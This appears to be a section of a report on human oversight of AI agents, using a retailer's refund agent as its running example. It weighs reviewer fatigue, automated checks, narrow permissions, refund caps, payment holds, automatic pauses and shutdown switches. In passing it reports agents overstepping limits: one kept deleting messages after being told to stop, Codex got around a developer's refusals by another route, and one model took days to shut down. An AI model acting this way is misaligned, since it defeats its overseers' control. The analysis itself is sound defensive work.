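Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched their agents in real time. They mostly reviewed the finished work, and during a run they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long. This was often reasonable, because they tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly. The same approach would work badly for the retailer, because an agent takes no longer to issue a wrong refund than a correct one.

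People who do check an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise a web-browsing agent. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

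A person can't understand what they are approving if the request doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the refund agent might ask to pay a $40 refund on an order without mentioning that the parcel arrived on time.

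Clear descriptions don't guarantee good decisions either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and every permission request described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny each action allowed, on average, 40% of these seven. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

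Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nobody's real files or money were at stake, so the 40% isn't a rate of mistakes. Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action, yet they felt no less in control.

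An agent may not stop when told to, though stopping it should be the easy step. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that correcting an agent partway through a task didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

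An agent can also try to get around a refusal. In an interview for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer described refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that products have built-in controls for interrupting, pausing and taking over from the agent. For the retailer, that could be a button that cuts off the agent's access to the payment system.

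### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

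Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The results suggest that having a person review whatever the software lets through would add little. The software check missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%. If people and software made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16, so some commands are apparently hard for both to catch.

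These results call for caution because Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study to justify its change of default and designed both the check and the comparison. The programmer Simon Willison also pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. It may do worse in real use, since *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic estimate that it missed 17%.

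The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and people who know they are in a test environment may reasonably assume that no command can do real damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. If indifference explains most of the result, developers working on their own projects could catch several times as many dangerous commands. But even if they caught four times as many, they would still approve nearly half.

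It's harder to say how the planted command affected the result. It was clearly dangerous, so it should have been easier to recognise than most real mistakes. But it appeared without warning during routine work, whereas a real agent might first do something odd that puts its user on guard. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

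Anthropic's analysis of real sessions avoids the problem of artificial projects. It covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions with the automated check, that mode would look safer than it was.

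### Approving without reviewing

Anthropic suggests that the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts partly reflects habit, but the rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the whole approach before work starts, when the user probably still has an opinion about it, whereas a permission prompt usually covers one command in the middle of a job. The rejection rate suggests that people use their judgement more when the question is worth thinking about, but they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design, and the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. An agent can also do poor work from a good plan, and the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues often assumed that an agent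 had done what its plan described.

Approval may not be worth paying for if the retailer's reviewers catch few bad refunds. As calculated earlier, it saves money if it stops more than one bad refund for every 200 reviewed. If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad refunds, at least 3.7% of the agent's refunds would have to be bad for approval to save money. At a 5% catch rate, 10% would have to be bad. Refunds are probably easier to judge than programming commands, so the retailer's staff may do better than Anthropic's testers. But if every refund needs approval, a reviewer handling 60 an hour reaches the fiftieth in 50 minutes. If only refunds above $200 need approval, at three an hour, reaching the fiftieth takes more than two eight-hour shifts.

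### Checking without catching

Careful checking can also fail. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that the supplied tests exposed in another third, and had a silent defect that those tests did not expose in the rest. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

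Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

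In 35 cases, participants ran a check that produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise it. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The retailer would therefore learn very little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, it's a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because nearly every failure will follow a long run of successes.

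### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to take over when it fails, which is when the job is hardest, but deprives them of the practice they need. She also cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Someone checking an AI agent's log of mostly correct refunds has a similar task.

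Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that both experts and novices were susceptible to automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Telling the retailer's staff to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to be enough.

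In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this argument to agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame both the design of agents and the effects of long-term use.

They argue that the design gives users too many jobs at once. A user has to grant permissions, check accuracy, judge safety and anticipate consequences while trying to get work done. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and its interface shows how it is working rather than what a person needs to know to judge it.

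Long use of agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them, and beginners may never develop those skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite an interview by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which a developer described struggling to change even a font size in code that an agent had written. They also cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

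They worry that training could make both problems worse. If companies treat users' approvals as a sign of success during training, a tired user who approves anything that reads well rewards the agent for confident, simplified summaries. Those summaries make it even easier to approve the next action without thinking.

The argument about design is well supported, including by the experiments described above. The argument about lost skills is plausible but less certain, because much of its evidence comes from essay writing, chatbots and older kinds of automation. It would be more convincing if researchers had followed the same people for months and found they caught fewer of an agent's errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility.

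They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check more often. But they were learning from one afternoon's feedback, which doesn't show that people can stay alert for a year.

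The evidence favours Mitchell and colleagues against another objection, that better interfaces will solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

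### What might help the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the overseer's job. In the retailer's case, a reviewer could write down what she would refund before she sees the agent's figure, so that the figure doesn't influence her. The software could group related actions, such as a change of bank details and the refund that follows, so she judges them together. Automated checks could handle whatever doesn't need judgement, leaving her fewer decisions.

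Their list also includes two measures mentioned earlier, planted errors and regular work without the agent. If a reviewer misses several of the planted errors, the retailer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. The retailer should also drop any target for refunds approved per hour, and shouldn't let anyone review work if they benefit from approving it.

These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Users may also dislike software that makes them stop and think. Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of system, so the retailer should test them on its own staff before relying on them. Planted errors are a good place to start because they also show whether the other measures are working.

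### Monitoring instead of approving

Perhaps approving every step is the wrong job to give people. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt about 9% of turns, and Anthropic sees this as a shift in strategy, with users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs their attention.

A survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues gives this view some support. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Ignoring routine file reads and studying every deletion is probably a better use of attention than trying to read everything.

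But these are people's descriptions of their own behaviour. In the same survey, only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents. Those interviews were mostly with Microsoft employees and took place in mid-2025, so habits may have changed since.

The interruption rate is also weak evidence of good oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. More importantly, the rate measures how often people stepped in, not how often they should have. The 91% of turns that went uninterrupted could mean that the agent did well or that nobody was watching.

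It is also unclear whether practice with agents makes people better overseers. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between experience with AI agents and fixing silent defects, but programming skill did seem to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the results suggest that the retailer should choose an overseer who has handled many refunds herself, even if she has never used an agent. They also make it more worrying that people may lose their knowledge of the work, as Mitchell and colleagues expect.

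Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers can't show whether monitoring is better than approving each action, because it compared human approval with software and had no monitoring group. A better experiment would follow experienced users on their own projects for several months. It would randomly assign some to approve each action and others to monitor the agent and interrupt it. Researchers would plant errors and secretly block any real damage. Some errors should do all their harm at once and others should do it gradually, since monitoring can only help with gradual harm. The researchers would record how long people took to notice each error, understand it, decide what to do and halt the agent. They would also record how much harm would have occurred and how much work got done.

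With one planted error per person, the experiment would need only about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the catch rate, from 13.6% to 27.2%. Anthropic recruited nearly four times that many in total.

If Anthropic is right, people who monitor the agent should prevent more harm than people who approve its actions, and should improve with experience. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, both groups should catch fewer errors over time, and should do worse at unaided work than similar people who never used the agent. Each could be partly right, since monitoring might prevent more harm than approval at first and still get worse every month. The retailer would then need to keep testing its most experienced overseers as well as its new ones.

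## How can harm be slowed without slowing the work?

If people are slow to notice a faulty agent, the retailer can limit the harm it does before they notice. Most ways to do this are ordinary engineering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Each reduces at least one part of the loss: the harm per minute, the time to intervene, or the share the retailer can't recover.

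### Narrow and expiring permissions

A refund tool could accept only the order in the open complaint and an amount no greater than the customer paid, rather than any order number and any amount. Safin and Balta call this restriction tool fencing. Like the $200 limit in the payment software described earlier, it works however the model behaves. It reduces the harm per minute because an agent that makes a mistake can no longer refund $4,000 on a $40 order.

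Expiring permissions limit how long harm can last, because the harm stops when the permission runs out, even if nobody has noticed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with a key that Crane had made for a different job. If the key had expired after that job, the agent couldn't have used it. But expiry does little if the system keeps renewing the key while the agent is running.

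The main drawback of restricting an agent's permissions is that the agent can't finish some of its work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested permissions on tasks from an invented company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 28% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Choosing permissions separately for each task removed 84%, but about 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% would be impractical. The 84% also slightly overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions removed by mistake.

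The retailer should be able to do better, because its agent does one kind of work and staff can choose the permissions by hand. Leaving the choice to the agent would be riskier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Test copies and small releases

An agent working in a test copy of the retailer's systems can make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. The harm per minute is zero while the agent stays inside the copy, but it may act outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that take a dangerous action because they mistake a shared system for a test one. A copied customer database also contains real email addresses, so a test agent that can send email may write to real customers. The retailer should replace the addresses and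 give the copy its own access keys.

Anthropic also warns that isolated environments take a lot of upkeep. Someone has to configure each new tool, and any tool that needs the network breaks the isolation. The agent can't pay a real customer from a test copy, so eventually it has to work on the live system.

The retailer can then release each new version to a few customers first. If the new version handles 5% of complaints, or three an hour, and the old version handles the rest, a misreading of the refund policy does a twentieth of the harm it would do at full volume. But rare faults take longer to appear. A fault that affects one complaint in 200 has a 95% chance of showing up within about 600 complaints, which takes ten hours at full volume but 25 eight-hour days at three complaints an hour.

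A small release also gives little protection against the retry fault described earlier, because the agent would issue 20 refunds a minute whether it received three complaints an hour or 60.

### Caps just above normal demand

The earlier cap of 100 evenly spaced refunds an hour reduces the harm per minute and cuts a daytime fault's lasting loss from $8,640 to $720. A cap of 75 would cut it to $540. But if complaints arrive at random, averaging 60 an hour, more than 75 would arrive in about one hour in 40, and some customers would wait. More than 100 would almost never arrive in an hour. Saving another $180 per fault may not justify the extra delay, especially if faults are rare.

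Real demand is less regular than this. After a courier strike, the retailer might receive 300 complaints in an hour, so a manager needs a quick way to raise the cap. The agent shouldn't be able to raise it.

The retailer should cap the total amount refunded as well as the number of refunds, because a cap on number alone would allow ten $900 refunds as readily as ten $40 refunds. Both caps should apply to all copies of the agent combined, since ten copies with separate caps of 100 refunds an hour could pay 1,000 refunds an hour.

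### Delayed execution

If the payment software holds each refund for an hour, staff have an hour to cancel it. The refund goes ahead unless someone objects, so staff don't need to look at the ordinary ones, as they would if every refund needed prior approval. The delay reduces the share of wrongly refunded money that the retailer can't recover, because cancelling a payment is much easier than asking a customer to return it.

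*Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole task before letting an agent's actions take effect. The agent makes its reversible changes in a shadow copy of the data, while anything for the outside world waits in an outbox. For a refund, the payment and the confirmation email could wait there together, so that staff don't cancel the refund after the customer has received the email.

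Safin and Balta propose a similar draft stage for changes to official records. If the record system has no drafts, the organisation has to build a separate stage, which adds delay. Delays don't suit every action, since an agent that needs an answer from the courier can't continue while its question sits in an outbox. They also help only if someone notices the fault in time.

### Backups and undo

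When it's too late to cancel an action, staff may still be able to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a complete undo: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A completed refund doesn't meet the second condition because the retailer needs the customer to send the money back, and an email no longer meets the third once the customer has read it.

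Undoing a single change can destroy other people's work, just as restoring a whole backup can. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved both people's legitimate text in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

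In a database test, undoing the agent's creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a simple before-and-after comparison. The retailer's software should therefore reverse an agent's edit only if nobody has changed the same field since. This takes more work to build than a nightly backup, and staff still have to resolve conflicting edits.

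Some actions can't be undone but can be put right at a known cost. For example, if the agent wrongly cancels an order, the retailer might be able to replace it and pay $15 for faster delivery. Waghmare and Sufi suggest pre-approved budgets for such actions. With a budget of $150 a day, the agent could cancel ten orders without asking, and the retailer could afford to correct them all. Budgets don't suit actions such as disclosing a customer's private data, which money can't put right.

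*POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that prepare a corrective action for each step and run those actions in reverse order if the task fails. But restoring the agent itself to an earlier point can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which this led to a double payment. The restored agent may have no record of the first payment, so it pays again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject a second payment with the same number. This would also stop the repeated payments in the earlier example, with almost no effect on genuine customers.

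The retailer may have to build much of this itself. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions or their effects. Even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects, such as payments.

### Automatic pauses

Software can also pause an agent when its activity looks unusual, so that intervention comes sooner. Stock exchanges have similar pauses for sudden falls in prices. In the United States, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A separate rule pauses a single stock for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average, while the rest of the market continues. The retailer could similarly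 pause refunds while the agent keeps reading complaints and drafting replies.

Badly chosen thresholds can make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading when the market fell 5%, and again at 7%, but suspended the system within days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the system had closed the market for the second time that week, less than half an hour after opening. Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together, and the regulator concluded that the system had done more harm than good.

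*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found that prices become more volatile as a trading halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Traders may be hurrying to sell while they still can, though researchers disagree about whether this happened in China.

Honest customers are unlikely to rush for refunds in the same way, because they don't know when the software will pause. But the retailer could easily repeat the mistake of stopping again too soon. After a 15-minute pause, about 15 customers are waiting. Handling them all at once could trigger another pause, so the agent should restart slowly.

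The threshold also affects how often the software stops the agent needlessly. Suppose it pauses refunds at the 11th request in a five-minute period. If requests arrive at random, averaging one a minute, it would pause them more than once in an eight-hour day. Pausing at the 16th request would reduce false pauses to about one every 150 days. A fault that makes 20 requests a minute would still trigger the pause in under a minute, and the five extra refunds would cost $200.

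If the retailer also uses the evenly spaced cap, the software must count requests rather than payments, because the cap would keep the number of payments too low to trigger the pause.

### Stopping every copy

Stopping agents one at a time can be expensive. Suppose a retailer has ten agents that each pay out $800 a minute in wrong refunds, and stopping each one takes a minute. The agents would pay out $44,000 if the retailer stopped them in turn, but $8,000 if it stopped them all after one minute. The retailer could stop them all together with a switch in the payment system that rejects every agent's credentials.

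Someone must know which agents are running and what credentials they use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly checking it against the agents actually running, and denying access to unlisted agents. This matters because some agents can start others. At OpenAI, ten days passed between the decision to begin stopping the evaluation and the shutdown of the last known version of its main model.

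A shutdown also stops genuine refunds and may leave some cases half finished, with the money paid but the customer's record unchanged. An untested switch may not work when needed, so the retailer should practise the shutdown to find out how long it takes, whether any agent keeps running, and how staff would handle the waiting customers.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure can avoid a harmful mistake. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated person for help, but it had to notice that it needed to.

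One measure combines the share of problems the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant, so it can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five problems by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. Newer models are much better. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in early December, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 across both kinds of task, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its improvement on one kind of task carried over to the other.

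The simulated person always answers immediately, but a real supervisor may be busy with other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person about it, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits.

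The model also shows when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the retailer's records, and that each search finds it half the time if it's there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

Wang and colleagues used 864 artificial cases to test a method for coordinating agents' questions to a person. It reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with common rules for when to ask. They assumed that the person's answers are always correct, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

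At night, the refund agent could set aside the cases it's unsure about and continue with the others. But an agent won't ask for approval when it's confidently wrong, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

### Automated checks

An automated check can vet actions without making the agent wait for a person. In Claude Code's automatic approval mode, the check allows or blocks an action before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and after repeated blocks a person takes over. The check reduces the harm per minute if it detects the harmful actions.

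In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about ten of the refund agent's 2,400 tool calls in an eight-hour shift. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In the comparisons described earlier, the check did better than the 1,053 testers who approved commands manually. It also did better in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions with the check and 6.3% with manual approval. The check is probably safer than the way many programmers approve commands.

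These figures don't show whether to use the check on critical systems, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payments. They compare it with ordinary approval, but a specialist who carefully reviews one planned change to a live database may do much better. The flagged sessions also came only from users who agreed to share their data, so they may not represent organisations with the most sensitive systems.

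More importantly, the error rate doesn't measure how much harm an error does. If an agent attempts one ruinous action a month, a check that misses 17% will let through about two a year. A programmer with good backups might accept that, but a hospital probably couldn't. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and when the company made the check the default in August, it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

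A check with a 17% miss rate may not prevent 83% of the loss from a repeated fault, because if it accepts the first wrong refund, it may well accept hundreds more like it.

### Three measures for the refund agent

Suppose the agent starts reopening old complaints and pays 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each. Every refund has its own number, so the payment system doesn't treat them as duplicates. As before, staff stop the agent after 36 minutes during the day or eight hours at night, and the retailer permanently loses 30% of the money refunded.

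| Measure | What it changes | Lasting loss, day | Lasting loss, night | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | Nothing | $8,640 | $115,200 | None |
| Evenly spaced cap of 100 refunds an hour | Harm per minute | $720 | $9,600 | Delays when demand is unusually high |
| Pause at the 16th request in five minutes | Time to intervene | $180 | $180 | Refunds stop until staff restart them |
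| One-hour hold on payments | Share not recovered | $0 | $100,800 | Every refund arrives an hour later |

During the day, the hold on refunds prevents any loss if staff cancel the waiting payments, because they find the fault before any money leaves. At night, refunds from the first seven hours go out before anyone arrives. Holding overnight refunds until 9 a.m. would give staff an hour to check them, but customers would wait longer.

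A better combination is an automatic pause that also freezes refunds already on hold. In this example, no wrong refund would go out, even if everyone was asleep. But a mistaken pause at midnight could leave 480 customers waiting until morning.

The cap, the pause and the hold could all miss a thief who gets one false $40 refund every ten minutes. This adds only six refunds an hour to the usual 60, but costs the retailer $1,920 over eight hours if it recovers none of the money. A narrower permission might help more. For example, the refund tool could pay for a missing parcel only if the courier's records show that it never arrived.

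## How is a level chosen for a particular task?

Caps, pauses and holds limit what a fault can cost, but the retailer still has to decide which actions its agent may take without asking. It can do this in five steps:

1. List the kinds of action the agent can take.
2. Rate each kind for how often the agent gets it wrong, how much damage a mistake does, how fast mistakes can build up, and whether staff can undo them.
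3. Choose the form of oversight, such as monitoring, prior approval, an automated check or a block.
4. Work out the worst burst of errors that could happen before anyone stops the agent, and tighten the limits if the loss would be too large.
5. Name the person who answers for the decision.

Much of this appeared in a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit and colleagues. They advised companies to test whether an agent suits its task, require approval for high-stakes actions and make sure someone is accountable for harm. But they left open how the need for approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability.

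Agents have changed a lot since Shavit and colleagues wrote, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users now manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it harder to approve every step.

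Evidence about oversight has also improved since 2023, when Shavit and colleagues worried that hurried approval could become a "rubber stamp" and were unsure how useful automated monitoring would be. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A company following the 2023 advice today should probably rely less on human approval and more on automated checks.

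### Rating each action

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI offers a more detailed way to rate an agent's risks, treating risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. The framework is guidance rather than law, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

A mistake has more impact if the work tolerates little error, or if the agent can see sensitive data, reach outside systems or make changes that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complicated or the agent is exposed to untrusted data. Using another company's agent adds risk because the deployer may not be able to see or control everything the agent does. Systems with several interacting agents are also less predictable.

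By these standards, the refund agent is fairly risky. It sees customers' personal details, reads messages from strangers and sends emails that nobody can unsend. But the rating varies by action, since reading a complaint changes nothing while a mass email can reach every customer.

Speed isn't among IMDA's rating factors, although the framework discusses it elsewhere as a reason people struggle to stop harmful actions in time. The retailer should add it, because a tool that can pay 20 refunds a minute is more dangerous than one limited to 100 an hour.

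The rating is also slightly circular. It is supposed to determine the level of autonomy, but it depends partly on that level, because more autonomy makes mistakes more likely. The retailer can get around this by rating each action at the level it has in mind, then rating it again if it chooses a different level.

### Choosing the form of oversight

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, in which the person is an operator, a collaborator, an approver or an observer. These follow the levels of Feng and colleagues but leave out the consultant. IMDA's collaborator approves significant steps, such as any payment, while its approver is needed only for failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A $40 refund would therefore need approval from a collaborator but probably not from an approver.

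IMDA recommends putting checkpoints before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own. Its example of unusual behaviour is choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the retailer, it might be issuing a customer's fifth refund in a month, even if each is small. IMDA also advises blocking an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, so a $900 refund at midnight would wait until morning.

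The choice also includes how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent permission avoids repeated interruptions, but one hasty approval then covers every later use. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command of an approved type looks suspicious.

Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, used a simpler method for its own IT support agent. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

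The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

The retailer should copy the question about whether review is realistic, because approval is worth little if nobody has time to do it properly. But Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can change it again, but they can't undo whatever the impostor has already read or sent. A biweekly audit could also leave the problem unnoticed for days. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can use this method but not how safe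 the results are.

### Is approval worth its cost?

To decide where small refunds end and large ones begin, the retailer can compare the cost of a review with the money it saves. If the retailer loses the full amount of a wrong refund, approval pays for itself on refunds larger than:

cost of a review ÷ (share of refunds that are wrong × share of wrong refunds caught)

Suppose a careful review takes 75 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $24 an hour. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, one review in 200 prevents a loss. The break-even point is $0.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $100.

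Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers catch wrong refunds at the same rate, requiring approval saves more than it costs only for refunds above about $368. The $200 limit from the earlier examples makes sense if reviewers catch at least a quarter of the errors. The retailer can test this by planting wrong refunds and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewing all 480 refunds in an eight-hour day would cost $240 and, if reviewers catch half the errors, save about $96. Reviewing only the 24 refunds above $200 would cost $12 and save about $36 if those refunds average $300. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but requiring approval for every refund would leave the retailer $144 a day worse off than reviewing none.

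A slower review can be better value than a quick one. A 30-second review costs 20 cents, but if it catches 13.6% of errors, it is worthwhile only for refunds above about $147. The slower review costs more than twice as much but is worthwhile for refunds above $100, because it catches far more errors.

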